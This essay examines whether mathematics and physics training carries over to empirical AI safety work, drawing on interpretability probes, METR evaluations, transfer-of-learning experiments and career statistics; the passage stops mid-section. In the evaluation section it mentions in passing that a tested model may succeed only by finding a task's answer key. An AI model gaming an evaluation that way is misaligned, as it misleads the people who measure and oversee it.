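# How mathematics and physics training transfers to empirical AI safety research

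## What the training teaches and what the work requires

Empirical AI safety research runs experiments on trained AI models to learn how they might cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work is either interpretability, which studies what a neural network computes internally and how, or evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Many people in both areas hold degrees in mathematics or theoretical physics, and more are arriving. The safety researchers John Wentworth and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disagree about whether the field should recruit physicists. Their disagreement is partly about transfer, the use of something learned in one field on problems in another.

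### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input, such as text converted to numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of parameters, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear rule. In a language model, the final layer produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next.

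*Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), an essay on what physicists could bring to machine learning, describes the field's functions as "trained rather than explicitly programmed". Training starts with random parameters, many examples, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. If a language model gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, the loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, and zero when *p* is 1. The training program averages the loss over many examples, works out how the average would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the average. For a large model, it repeats this many thousands of times.

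A trained network can predict extremely well, but training doesn't produce an explanation of how it does so. A low loss doesn't show which internal method the network uses or what else it has learned, so researchers examine networks' internals and test them.

### What the degrees practise

Britain's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA) publishes statements, written by academics, of what a graduate in each subject should know and be able to do. The statements describe intended rather than measured outcomes and cover only one country, but they are a reasonable guide to how students spend their time.

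QAA's *Subject Benchmark Statement Mathematics, Statistics and Operational Research* (2023) describes mathematics as a subject of strict deduction from stated assumptions. Students learn to notice which assumption an argument uses and what no longer follows if that assumption is false, and to distinguish the validity of an argument from the truth of its premises. Theory-heavy courses add formal proof. Students also learn abstraction, which means removing a problem's details until it has the same form as another problem. For example, adding hours on a clock and turning a wheel by twelfths have the same structure, so a theorem about one also holds for the other. The statement includes programming "in service of computation". It also includes the design of experiments, but as a skill of statistics graduates. According to QAA, most of these courses develop the general skill of carrying expertise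 from one context to another, but a benchmark statement cannot establish that claim, which is the one at issue here.

A physics student spends more time on approximation. According to QAA's *Subject Benchmark Statement Physics, Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2025), physicists usually set up an idealised model, solve its equations and relate the answer to what experimenters observe. One of the statement's examples is the degenerate Fermi gas. Electrons in a metal repel each other and are attracted to every nearby nucleus. The model ignores nearly all of this but keeps the quantum rule that no two electrons may occupy the same state. It can be solved on paper, and it describes the electrons in a white dwarf star as well as those in a metal. Students learn to discard most of a problem, solve the rest exactly, and then ask what the discarded parts would have changed. Machine learning researchers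 do something similar with toy models, which are small networks or artificial tasks simple enough to analyse completely.

Physicists also practise order-of-magnitude estimates, which take a minute and can prevent a week of wasted work. For example, at two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single good graphics card, while a model with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes, which is too much for one card.

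Physicists differ in how much practice they have had at error analysis. QAA expects every physics graduate to be able to evaluate the uncertainty in the results of an investigation, but the regular practice comes from the laboratory. Theoretical physics courses usually replace "much or possibly all" conventional laboratory work with more mathematics and computing, so a theorist may have had little more practice than a mathematician at putting error bars on a measurement.

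### What they seldom practise

Neither degree offers much practice in building software with other people. In *Preparing physics students for 21st-century careers*, McNeil and Heron (2017), who led a US task force on physics degrees, reported that graduates in private-sector jobs regularly worked in teams, programmed and managed complex projects. They found that for most of these graduates, such skills had been a small part of their education.

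Physics departments teach more computing now, but students still pick up some professional computing skills elsewhere. For *Physics Computational Literacy*, Fredly, Odden and Zwickl (2025) interviewed 13 master's students of computational physics at the University of Oslo, where programming starts in the first semester. "Courses really fail at teaching you how to write good code," one of them said. The students had learned from online forums, friends, ChatGPT and summer jobs. The syllabus didn't cover debuggers, automated tests or computing clusters, and some students first encountered them in thesis research. Interviews with 13 students in one department can't show how common this gap is, but since Oslo teaches programming from the start, the gap is probably wider in departments that treat it as an extra.

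Physicists largely learn machine learning informally. Borca, Jiménez Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Results of the analysis of survey for young scientists on training quality*, surveyed 174 people, mostly early-career particle physicists. Roughly two thirds had learned it alone or from more experienced colleagues, and about 13% from university courses. Respondents used it mainly for classification, such as sorting particle collisions by type. Safety research studies the network itself, and someone can be good at using a network as a tool without ever having examined how it works inside.

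Large particle-physics experiments are an exception when it comes to software. They have their own onboarding and put considerable effort into teaching Python, C++, machine learning and automated code testing. *The Critical Importance of Software for HEP* (2025) reports that over 3,000 people have gone through the field's common training efforts. Someone from a collaboration of a thousand members may well know more about shared code than most new computer science graduates.

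Comparing results with baselines and running ablations are two further habits that belong more to machine learning than to either degree. A baseline is the score of a simple method on the same task. An ablation removes one component of a system and measures what changes. A physicist normally compares a measurement with a theory's prediction or a published value. Machine learning often has no theory that predicts how accurate a method should be, so an accuracy of 90% means little until someone has checked what a simpler method scores. The pace also differs, since an experiment on a small network may finish in minutes, and much of the skill lies in choosing the next quick experiment.

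### Two working weeks

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 about becoming "a big convert to probes", a technique Nanda described as simple, boring and effective. Probes are a good example of the work. A team might use one to find out whether a language model internally represents a statement as false even when its output treats the statement as true.

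A researcher feeds the model a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones and stores the activations, which are the numbers a middle layer produces. Each statement yields a list *h* of perhaps several thousand numbers. The probe is a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, with the weights *w* and the constant *b* fitted so that the sum is positive for false statements and negative for true ones. The fitting takes seconds. If the probe is right about 95% of new statements, the researcher spends the rest of the week testing whether that result means anything. Perhaps most of the false statements contain the word "not", and a baseline program that only looks for "not" does nearly as well. Perhaps the probe works for geography but fails on arithmetic. For the ablation, the researcher removes the component of *h* that lies along *w* while the model is running and checks whether its answers change.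 If they stay the same, the information may be present without the model using it. By Friday the researcher has thirty plots, most of which led nowhere, and possibly one claim they can defend when a colleague questions it.

In its job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic asks for people who are comfortable with "messy experimental science". Everyone on the team writes code and runs experiments, some quick ones in toy settings and others at scale in large models. The work has been shifting towards large models. Anthropic says that its early work mapped internal mechanisms and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models to learn why they behave as they do. A physicist's method of solving a simple case exactly is less useful for large models than for toy ones.

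METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks whose duration for a skilled person is known. The model attempts them, and an analyst fits a falling curve to its successes and failures, such as *p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)*, where *t* is the human time for a task, *k* sets how steeply success falls off, and *H* is the 50% horizon, since *p(H)* is one half.

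The curve is the quick part of the work. A new model has to work inside a scaffold, the program that lets it issue commands and see their results. METR's *Engineering Lead*, another job advertisement, mentions a hundred such agents running in parallel on different tasks, each task inside an isolated virtual machine. Somebody then reads the transcripts, because a model may have failed only because the task lacked a file it needed, or succeeded only because it found the answer key. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher who studied physics at university, says in the MATS profile page *Megan Kinniment*, "I think it's healthy to read transcripts." METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, from 2026, lists strong software engineering, speed, and the attention to detail to spot bugs in transcripts, with a feel for which plots are informative as nice to have.

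Both weeks use little mathematics, only a weighted sum and a fitted curve. People who lead projects may draw on more of their training. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* calls programming central to all empirical work, but adds that research leads do less of it and need more theoretical understanding and better judgement about what to try. By contrast, the methods in the theory track of MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, are "largely paper, pen, and proof". Even there, the group working on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that draws on algebraic geometry, wants people willing to run experiments.

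### Three explanations of a mover's success

If a physicist moves into interpretability and is doing well within two years, there are at least three possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

Content transfer is the reuse of a specific theory or theorem. Physicists have plenty to reuse, since *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) traces several core machine-learning techniques to physics, including Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. If the benefit of the training comes from content, people should do best in areas where the theory they know applies. An algebraic geometer should do well in singular learning theory but have no particular advantage in running evaluations. The advantage should also be easy for others to acquire, since a machine-learning researcher can read the textbook or find a co-author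 who has.

Method transfer is the reuse of a working habit, such as solving a simplified case first, estimating orders of magnitude or reporting errors. *Post-Workshop Report on Science meets Engineering in Deep Learning, NeurIPS 2019, Vancouver* (2020) argues that physics has developed a *forma mentis*, a cast of mind, for handling complex problems without full rigour, and that physicists can therefore stand between mathematicians and engineers. This is plausible, but the argument comes from people who favour the idea and has no comparison group behind it. If method transfer occurs, people should have an advantage even on problems that share no content with their degree. The advantage should also depend on which habits they practised, so experimentalists should do better with error bars and theorists with toy models.

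The remaining explanation is a selection effect, meaning that the groups differ because of who entered the training, not what it taught. Careers advice sometimes treats the degree this way. To test someone's fit for theoretical safety research, 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether they could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science, whether or not they attended one. If selection explains the success, equally able people from other fields, such as chemistry or economics, should do as well, and so should people who won a place on the course but left after a year. Most of the physicists' advantage should also disappear when comparing people who had the same test scores at eighteen. Selection also happens later, because only some graduates try to move into safety research, and those who try and fail rarely write about it.

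A clean test would randomly assign half of a group of several hundred equally able eighteen-year-olds to study physics, then compare the two halves fifteen years later. Nobody is going to run that experiment, and the existing evidence is weaker. Most of it cannot rule out selection as an explanation.

Three questions can help judge whether a particular research result is evidence of transfer. The first is which part of the training it used. A named theorem points to content, and a way of simplifying the problem points to method. A result that used neither is no evidence of transfer, even if physicists produced it. The second is whether people trained in machine learning found the same thing, or could have. If they found it independently at about the same time, the physics may have helped but wasn't necessary. The third, which guards against counting only successes, is whether any failure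 came from the training, for example from trusting an elegant simple case that left out what mattered.

The evidence begins with experiments on reasoning outside one's own field, because they test transfer most directly. Statistics on the careers and publications of people who changed fields come next, followed by research results, from scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data or computing power) to the statistics of evaluations. The remaining evidence is records of recruitment drives and training programmes, then reports from people who made the move and from employers, including what the employers say they need.

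## Experiments on reasoning outside one's own field

For most of Western history, educated people assumed that studying a hard subject trains the mind for everything else, a view psychologists call the doctrine of formal discipline. Plato believed it of arithmetic, and English schoolmasters later used it to defend teaching Latin. Anyone who expects a physics degree to improve someone's judgement about neural networks holds a version of this doctrine, unless they mean only that the two fields share some equations.

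### The first tests

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, challenged the doctrine experimentally by giving people narrow practice and measuring how far the benefit spread. Five people practised marking every printed word that contained both *e* and *s* until they had improved considerably. Before and after this practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words and capital As. Only part of the improvement carried over to these other tasks. Accuracy rose most when a task shared something with the practised one, such as the letter *s* or the width of the column.

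Another subject, W., spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. W.'s time fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, W. became hardly any faster, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

Eight more people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between and still became 5% to 14% faster, a gain that a reader might otherwise have credited to the training.

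Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads through "identical elements", the parts that two tasks have in common. On that view, a physicist's advantage in safety research should be limited to what the two fields share, whether theorems or specific habits such as putting error bars on a measurement. But the samples were very small, with only one subject in several experiments, and practice such as four hours of marking verbs is a poor proxy for years of university study.

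### Near and far transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between similar situations, from far transfer, between situations that look unrelated. A particle physicist who has spent years fitting curves to collision data uses near transfer when fitting curves to a neural network's loss. Applying skepticism learned in the laboratory to a newspaper's crime figures would be far transfer.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that researchers had made little progress on far transfer because they were comparing unlike cases. Three of the nine dimensions in their scheme describe what a person carries over, namely the kind of skill, the change in performance the researcher looks for, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six describe how far the new situation is from the original one in subject, place, time, purpose, social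 setting, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken. Since a study can be far on one dimension and near on another, Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, an objection that also applies to any meta-analysis that averages the whole literature.

The scheme also shows that the experiments cover little of a career change. A physicist who joins an evaluations team changes subject, works with other people on shared code, and may need to recall a lesson from ten years earlier without being told which one. In the main studies of advanced training, students take a written test alone for about an hour. The questions come from outside their subject, but almost everything else is familiar. None of these studies measured research output. Kuncel, reviewing work on critical thinking, knew of no long-term study in which critical-thinking training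 had produced more economic value than training in basic skills such as reading and mathematics.

Failure on such tests is probably more informative than success, because someone who doesn't apply a rule when a question invites it is unlikely to apply it unprompted in research. Attridge's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Mathematics and Deductive Reasoning Skills* (2013), describes one large failure to transfer. In a 2010 study, 11,430 television viewers practised reasoning, memory and planning tasks online for six weeks. They improved on every task they practised, but not on an untrained reasoning test that the researchers considered closely related.

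### Graduate students in four fields

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, objected that none of the discouraging studies had included people who spend years in a field and keep applying its rules. They tested graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan on arrival and again at the start of the third year.

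The test took 40 to 60 minutes. In one statistical question, the leading baseball batter averages about .450 after two weeks, yet nobody has ever finished a season that high. The right answer is that a high early average may be luck. In a methodological question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen 12%. The most damaging reply is that crime fell 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size. Other questions involved conditional reasoning, or working out what follows from a rule of the form "if *p*, then *q*". In one example, an airport official must decide which health forms to turn over to check that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera inoculation. The official should turn over the forms marked "entering" and those that show no cholera inoculation.

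The table gives the average gains of the students who took the test twice, in standard deviations of the individual gains. Each figure is the reported *t* statistic divided by the square root of the number of students.

| Field | Students | Statistics and method | Conditional reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.33 |
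| Chemistry | 18 | under 0.24 (not significant) | under 0.24 (not significant) |

Familiarity with the test doesn't explain the gains, because 129 other medical students who took it twice within about six weeks did not improve on the reasoning questions. Selection, discussed in the previous section, is also a less plausible explanation than usual, because the four groups in the table started with statistically indistinguishable scores on both kinds of reasoning and then diverged. People who choose psychology may still be readier to learn this kind of reasoning.

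The evidence on conditional reasoning is weaker than the evidence on statistical reasoning. At Michigan, gains in conditional reasoning did not differ significantly between fields, so the data don't establish that lawyers gained more than chemists. Attridge also points out that later researchers doubt whether puzzles about which cards or forms to turn over measure conditional reasoning, because people may pick whatever seems relevant as they read the question.

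### What the chemistry result suggests about physicists

Eighteen chemists are too few to rule out a gain as large as the medical students'. Lehman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles, testing first-year and third-year students in the same term. On statistics and method, 31 first-year chemists averaged 29% and 25 third-years averaged 34%, a difference that could easily be chance. On conditional reasoning, the third-years did slightly worse. Students in the social branches of psychology averaged 41% on statistics and method in the first year and 64% in the third. Psychology students in the more biological and experimental branches showed no improvement, although there were only 17 of them. Lehman and colleagues think the students in the social branches improved because they practised on messy, everyday human behaviour.

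None of these studies included physics students, so any conclusion about physicists is inferred from chemists. Lehman and colleagues attribute the chemistry result to the courses, which included no statistics in the first two years and hardly any confounded variables (outside factors that vary along with the supposed cause). They wrote that chemistry has "the luxury of not being confronted with messy problems".

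Much of this is true of theoretical physics. Electrons are identical and experiments on them involve no self-selection, so a student can finish the degree without thinking much about control groups. Laboratory courses do cover measurement noise. A reasonable guess is that an experimental physicist would beat the chemists on the batting average question and do no better than they did on the police chief question. Lehman and colleagues couldn't have detected such a difference, because their statistical and methodological questions didn't separate into two abilities and they combined the scores.

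The police-chief question is the one that resembles interpretability work, because a researcher has to suspect that a probe is only detecting the word "not" before they can test that possibility.

If physicists do lack this habit, they can probably acquire it quickly. In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett reports that sessions of under an hour have taught people to apply the law of large numbers (bigger samples give more reliable averages) to everyday problems, and that some of the benefit lasted for weeks. Nisbett also describes asking people why a second meal at an excellent restaurant so often disappoints. First-year undergraduates suggest that the chef has left, while people with science doctorates nearly always give the statistical answer that an outstanding first meal was partly luck. Nisbett gives no percentages and doesn't separate the sciences, but the observation is somewhat at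 odds with the chemistry result. Scientists may learn the habit through years of research rather than in two years of courses, or those who never learn it may leave the field.

A 1990 study by Lehman and Nisbett came closer to physics. It followed undergraduates through four years of college, including natural science students but no mathematics students, as Attridge and Inglis (2013) recount in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*. The natural science students who took more mathematics courses improved more at conditional reasoning. This is a correlation among students who chose their own courses, and the conditional reasoning questions were again puzzles about what to turn over.

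### One year of advanced mathematics

Attridge and Inglis used a more direct test and a comparison group. They recruited pupils of about 16 from five English schools, where mathematics is optional from that age, and tested them at the beginning and end of the school year. Forty-four pupils taking mathematics and 38 taking English literature but not mathematics completed both rounds. The mathematics course taught no logic, and only one of the 929 questions in three years of examinations contained an explicit "if … then" sentence.

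The test had 32 questions about imaginary cards. Suppose the rule is "if a card has a T, it also has a 7". If a card has no 7, it follows that it has no T, because a card with a T would also have a 7. Logicians call this inference *modus tollens*. But if a card has no T, it doesn't follow that it has no 7, because the rule doesn't restrict cards without a T.

After a year of mathematics, pupils rejected the invalid second inference more often, by 0.61 standard deviations. They also more often rejected the invalid step from "there is a 7" to "there is a T" (0.47) and accepted the simple valid step from T to 7 (0.41). But they accepted *modus tollens*, which is also valid, less often than before (0.45). The literature pupils showed no significant change on any of the four inferences.

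Overall, the mathematics pupils moved about half a standard deviation towards the logician's answers, but 0.88 towards the "defective" reading of "if", which treats a rule as irrelevant to a case unless its first half is true. Attridge and Inglis suggest that this is because pupils reason forwards from assumptions in school algebra. To solve *x*² + 8*x* + 19 = 0, a pupil rewrites it as (*x* + 4)² + 3 = 0, notices that a square cannot be negative, and concludes that no real number works. For *modus tollens*, a pupil may have to suppose there is a T, deduce a 7, notice the contradiction, and then give up the T. Pupils don't regularly practise that move until they meet proof by contradiction.

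Interpreting the ablation in the earlier probe example relies on the rule that if the model uses the information, removing it changes the answers. If the answers stay the same, it follows by *modus tollens* that the model wasn't using the information, though this conclusion is only as reliable as the rule. If the answers change, concluding that the model was using the information is the kind of mistake the mathematics pupils had learned to avoid, because the removal may have broken something else.

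The lesson probably would not carry over to a sentence about models. In a second study in Attridge's thesis, university mathematicians shifted in the same way on abstract questions but did not change on questions with everyday content. In a further experiment, mathematics students reasoned differently when the same rule read "*p* only if *q*", which suggests that they were responding more to the wording than to the logic. The thesis concludes that the evidence doesn't support formal discipline, while the journal article, published six months later, says that Plato's claim has "some merit". The disagreement is largely about whether a change counts as an improvement when people get worse at one valid inference.

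Selection doesn't easily explain the school result. The mathematics pupils began with higher scores on an intelligence test, but not on the conditional questions, and the shift remained after adjusting for intelligence and earlier grades. But they had all chosen the subject, and the course may have less effect on pupils who are required to take it.

Studies that compare people at a single point in time are much harder to interpret. In *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, Cresswell and Speelman (2020) gave well-known puzzles to 197 people at an Australian university, from first-year students with weak school mathematics to research mathematicians. On a card puzzle with an "if … then" rule, 5% of the weakest group and 37% of the mathematicians chose correctly. However, first-year students on the advanced course did about as well as the mathematicians on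 the whole set of puzzles, despite having decades less mathematics. This would be expected if most of the gap existed before university, but also if there were a ceiling on what mathematics can teach.

One puzzle in the set tests whether people know that small samples vary more than large ones. Participants had to say which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, records more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The smaller hospital does, with roughly 55 such days a year against 25. Only 47% of the research mathematicians got this right, and the differences between the groups were not significant. Cresswell and Speelman note that many mathematicians never study sampling. A mathematics doctorate therefore doesn't guarantee this knowledge, which an evaluator needs when comparing a model's scores on 15 tasks and on 45.

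### How physicists sort problems

The best-known study of physicists' expertise within their own field, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), had people sort mechanics problems into groups. According to Wolf's *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (2012), the study established the view that novices sort by surface features, such as ramps or pendulums, and experts by the principle that solves the problem. Suppose one problem asks how much force holds a block still on a ramp, another how fast a block is moving at the bottom of a ramp, and a third how fast a spring launches a ball. A novice groups the two ramp problems, while an expert groups the second and third because conservation of energy solves both.

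The two groups may be less distinct than that. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh compared three introductory classes, each of more than a hundred students, with physics graduate students. Their related paper *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* reused some of the original problems, and its findings contrast with those of Chi and colleagues.

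The experts sorted the problems by the laws of mechanics, which they already knew. They could ignore the ramp because they knew that energy was what mattered. Physicists who move into interpretability often hope to bring this skill of seeing past the details to the principle, but they have no such list of principles for neural networks and may not know which details to ignore. Sorting mechanics problems therefore cannot show whether a physicist looks for deep structure in a field they don't know.

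Experts do sometimes apply principles from their own field outside it. Nisbett describes giving University of Michigan professors questions about sunk costs, such as whether to sit through a bad film because the ticket is already paid for. Economists applied the rule of ignoring money already spent much more often than biologists or humanities professors did, in both personal choices and policy questions. Undergraduates who had taken one economics course did no better than those who had taken none. The economists had used the rule for years, and these were problems it could be applied to directly. The equivalent for physicists would be a neural network problem that has a symmetry or a conserved quantity.

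Recent work suggests another reason why people who reason well in their own field may reason less well outside it. Braithwaite and Rafferty (2025), in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, propose that people reason about general statements partly by recalling specific examples. Someone who knows that every multiple of four is even may conclude that every even number is a multiple of four, until they think of six. A newcomer to interpretability may reason as carefully as a more experienced colleague and still accept a bad inference about a probe, because they haven't yet seen cases where that inference fails.

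## Statistics on physicists and mathematicians who changed fields

Graduate surveys and publication records cover the years that a change of field takes, so they can show how many people leave physics and mathematics, what work they find and how often other researchers cite them. They are much worse at showing why a move succeeded, because people choose whether to move and those who fail tend to disappear from the data (survivorship bias).

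### Where new doctorates go

The American Institute of Physics (AIP) surveys each year's new physics doctorates in the winter after they graduate. Their traditional next step is a postdoc, a temporary research job usually at a university. *Physics Doctorates* (Mulvey and Pold, 2019) reports that the share taking a postdoc fell from 67% in 2004 to 45% in 2016, with potentially permanent jobs making up the difference.

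The shift has since slowed. *Physics Doctorates* (Mulvey, 2019), a companion report, shows that 40% of physics PhDs from the classes of 2015 and 2016 were in potentially permanent jobs. The figure for the classes of 2021 and 2022 was 43%, according to *Career Paths for Physicists*, a leaflet from Sigma Pi Sigma, the US physics honour society.

*Careers by the numbers* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reports that 63% of these permanent jobs were outside physics for the classes of 2021 and 2022. Software and data science together made up about a third of the permanent jobs, which is roughly one in seven of all the new doctorates who stayed in the country. In 2015 and 2016, software alone made up almost a quarter of permanent jobs, or about one in ten of all the new doctorates who stayed. Mulvey gives no separate figure for data science in those years, so the combined share may have grown by less than the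 difference between these figures.

The best source for mathematicians is the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation. Its *MPS Directorate Profile* combines mathematics with physics, chemistry and materials science, so the figures are only a rough guide to mathematicians. Among new doctorate recipients who had a definite job other than a postdoc, the share going into business or industry was 57% in 2002, 55% in 2012 and 78% in 2022. The share going to educational institutions fell from 39% in 2012 to 18% in 2022.

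AIP has also begun asking about AI. In *AI Use Among Physics Degree Recipients*, Mulvey (2025) reports that 40% of new physics PhDs from 2023–24 routinely used AI tools at work, most often to write or debug code. Far fewer developed AI models, although PhDs were twice as likely to do so as people with bachelor's or master's degrees. PhDs in permanent jobs were more likely than postdocs to use AI tools to develop machine-learning models.

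Most of this work is probably not safety research, which neither AIP nor NCSES counts separately. One respondent built camera-based detection for self-driving vehicles. Another, a postdoc, trained large models to estimate the distances to galaxies and worked on making the results trustworthy, which is closer to safety research.

Many people also change fields before the doctorate, and employment surveys don't count them as movers. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients who earned a bachelor's degree related to doctorate* shows that 81% of new doctorate recipients in mathematics in 2024 had a bachelor's degree in the same broad field, compared with 79% in the physical sciences and only 38% in computer science. Many of the remaining computer scientists probably studied engineering, but some will have started in physics or mathematics. Comparing "physicists" with "computer scientists" in machine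 learning therefore partly means comparing people who switched late with people who switched early.

### Skills and pay

Physicists in software jobs mostly don't report using physics, which suggests that content transfer is not common. Mulvey (2020), in *Physics Doctorates*, covers the skills that the classes of 2015 and 2016 used at work. Outside academia, the most common technical skills were problem solving, programming, and design and development, and the most common non-technical skill was teamwork. Physics PhDs working in software were less likely to use basic or advanced physics than those in engineering or physics. They were also the most likely to feel underemployed, though they reported the highest overall satisfaction.

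These answers fit method transfer better than content transfer, but they are weak evidence for either. "Problem solving" is so broad that almost anyone in a technical job would tick it, and AIP doesn't ask computer scientists the same question. Later classes gave similar answers. Gary (2025), in *Business, STEM jobs offer strong starting salaries to new physics PhDs*, reports that the vast majority of people who earned doctorates from 2018 to 2022 used technical problem solving at least monthly, and that many used programming and advanced mathematics as often.

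The AIP survey also had information on only 44% of the classes of 2015 and 2016. About a third of that information came from thesis advisers, who could report a former student's job but not the skills it used, so the skills data come from under 30% of graduates. The data don't include anyone who had left the United States. The 6% unemployment rate for those classes may well be too low, because an adviser is more likely to have kept in touch with a student who became a postdoc than with one who tried software and gave up.

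Pay gives people a strong reason to move. The table shows median starting salaries in 2024, in US dollars, for doctorate recipients with definite plans after graduation. The nonprofit figures come from NCSES's *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*, and the rest come from NCSES's *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector*.

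| Field of doctorate | Industry | Nonprofit | Academic job | Postdoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 180,000 | 140,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 150,000 | 125,000 | 68,000 | 70,000 |
| Physical sciences | 120,000 | 97,500 | 65,140 | 65,000 |

Mathematicians who go into industry start on more than twice the salary of those who take academic jobs. The median starting salary for physicists in permanent private-sector jobs rose from $105,000 in 2015–16 to $125,000 in 2021–22, but US consumer prices rose at least as fast.

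High pay doesn't show that the doctorate taught anything useful. According to Sigma Pi Sigma, new physics graduates with only a bachelor's degree start at about $70,000 in private-sector science and technology jobs. The people earning $125,000 are five to seven years older and have been through another round of selection, so the difference in pay isn't necessarily a return on the doctorate. Physicists who leave are also not a random sample of physicists, because they tend to have wanted the work. Mulvey found that new doctorates who hoped to be in academia or government in ten years' time were three and a half times as likely to take a postdoc as those aiming for the private sector.

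### The Insight fellowship

During the 2010s, the main organised route from a physics doctorate into American industry was the Insight Data Science fellowship, which the company Insight started in 2012. The fellowship was open to people with doctorates in many sciences and lasted seven weeks, full-time. Insight promised "No classes, no textbooks" in its *Data Science Fellows Program*. Former fellows mentored each fellow in building a working data project, such as a tool that picks out Yelp reviews written by parents. Fellows also met more than 50 working data scientists and finished with interviews at technology companies.

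Carlos Faham, a fellow in 2015, recalls being turned down by every company before Insight's seven-week programme and being pursued with offers by some of the same companies afterwards. Faham's ability can't have changed much in seven weeks. The companies were probably responding to a finished project and to Insight's recommendation, so some of what keeps physicists out of a new field may be a lack of evidence that they can do the work.

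Insight said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* in 2020 that 88% of fellows accepted a job in their chosen field within six months, with a median wait of eight weeks and an average starting salary just above $127,000. It received over 15,000 applications a year. Insight said it had more than 1,400 fellows by spring 2018 and more than 3,000 by 2020, which suggests that it admitted about 700 a year, or roughly one for every twenty applications. A programme that selective could report excellent results even if its teaching had no effect. Insight found that its fellows earned 24% more than Glassdoor's figures for their industry, but a comparison with applicants it had narrowly rejected would have been more useful.

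It also had a financial reason to choose people who were already nearly employable. A fellow owed $24,000, or 12% of gross income for two years, but only if they found a relevant job within six months that paid at least $90,000. At the average salary, the income share came to about $30,000.

Survivorship bias could affect such figures. *Analysis of Insight Data Science Fellows* (srcole, 2018), an independent blog post, uses the public list of fellows with their backgrounds and jobs. The list contained 794 people when Insight was advertising more than 1,400 fellows. Some of the others may have finished too recently to appear, but a list of fellows and their employers is also likely to leave out people who had no job.

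Among those who did appear, srcole found very few links between a fellow's original field and later job. Biologists held senior positions slightly more often than average (22% against 18%) and mathematicians less often (10%), but srcole had tested hundreds of combinations and didn't treat any of these differences as statistically significant. If physics training were especially good preparation for data science, physicists should have stood out, but the only pattern reported for them was that the payments company Square hired a disproportionate number. The result fits better with Insight having selected able people from every field, though data science may also draw on skills that all quantitative doctorates teach.

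Insight moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic and suspended several of its programmes. In October 2020 it invited applications for a fully remote session in winter 2021, the last intake on record (Insight, 2020). It seems to have stopped without announcing a closure.

The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support* describes how the Swartz and Sloan foundations helped bring physicists and mathematicians into the field for more than 30 years. The programme funded over 100 postdocs and placed them in experimental laboratories, so theorists worked alongside the people collecting the data. This route into research is slower than seven weeks of building a portfolio, but it is a closer model for empirical safety research. The Swartz Foundation is closing the programme for lack of money.

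### The pivot penalty

Whether people who change fields do good research is a harder question than whether they find jobs. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses millions of papers and patents to examine how the impact of researchers' work changes as they move away from their earlier work.

They measured the distance by comparing reference lists. For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal and compared those counts with the ones from the author's earlier papers. If *a* is the list of counts for the earlier papers and *b* the list for the new one, then

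*pivot = 1 − (a·b) / (|a| |b|)*

where *a·b* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and *|a|* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them.

Suppose a particle physicist's earlier papers cited *Physical Review D* 80 times and the *Journal of High Energy Physics* 60 times. The physicist's new paper, on neural networks, cites *Physical Review D* 3 times and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 4 times. Counting citations to the three journals in that order gives *a* = (80, 60, 0) for the earlier papers and *b* = (3, 0, 4) for the new one. Then *a·b* = 240, *|a|* = 100 and *|b|* = 5, so the pivot is 1 − 240/500 = 0.52. If the new paper cited only the machine-learning journal, its pivot would be 1, even if every equation in it came from particle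 physics.

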